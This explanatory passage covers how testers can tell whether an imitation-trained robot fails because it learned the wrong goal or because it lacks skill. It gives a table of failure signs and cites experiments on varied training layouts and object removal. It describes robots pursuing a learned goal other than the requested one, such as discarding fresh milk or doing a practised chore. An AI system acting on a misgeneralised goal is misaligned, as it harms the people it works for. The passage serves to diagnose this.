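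It is debatable whether these policies have goals, since they learned by imitation, not reward, and Chen and colleagues use "retrieval-like" only to describe behaviour. Developers should still distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, because the two need different remedies. If a robot throws out fresh milk because it has the wrong goal, more grasping practice would only make it better at doing so. Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm on layouts in which the same instruction required different movements, and success with objects in new positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40. The number of demonstrations was the same, so the variety probably caused the improvement.

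To tell the two apart, a tester can record these things in every failed trial:

| What to record | Suggests a wrong goal | Suggests a lack of skill |
|---|---|---|
| First object touched | A different one, with a clean grasp | The right one, followed by a slip or drop |
| What the robot completed | Another recognisable chore | Nothing |
| Result with the competing object removed | The robot now does the requested chore | The robot still fails |
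| Result with the competing object moved | The robot follows it | Little change |

When Fang and colleagues removed the practised task's object from the scene, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, so the robots had at least some of the skill they needed. Removing an object also makes the scene less crowded, which could explain part of the improvement. A tester can check this by removing an unrelated object instead.

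These records are useful only if the test separates the intended goal from others that would produce the same behaviour. If the laundry basket stood beside the bed in every training home, a robot might have learned to drop clothes beside the bed rather than in the basket. Testing it in an unfamiliar home would reveal this only if the tester put the basket somewhere else.
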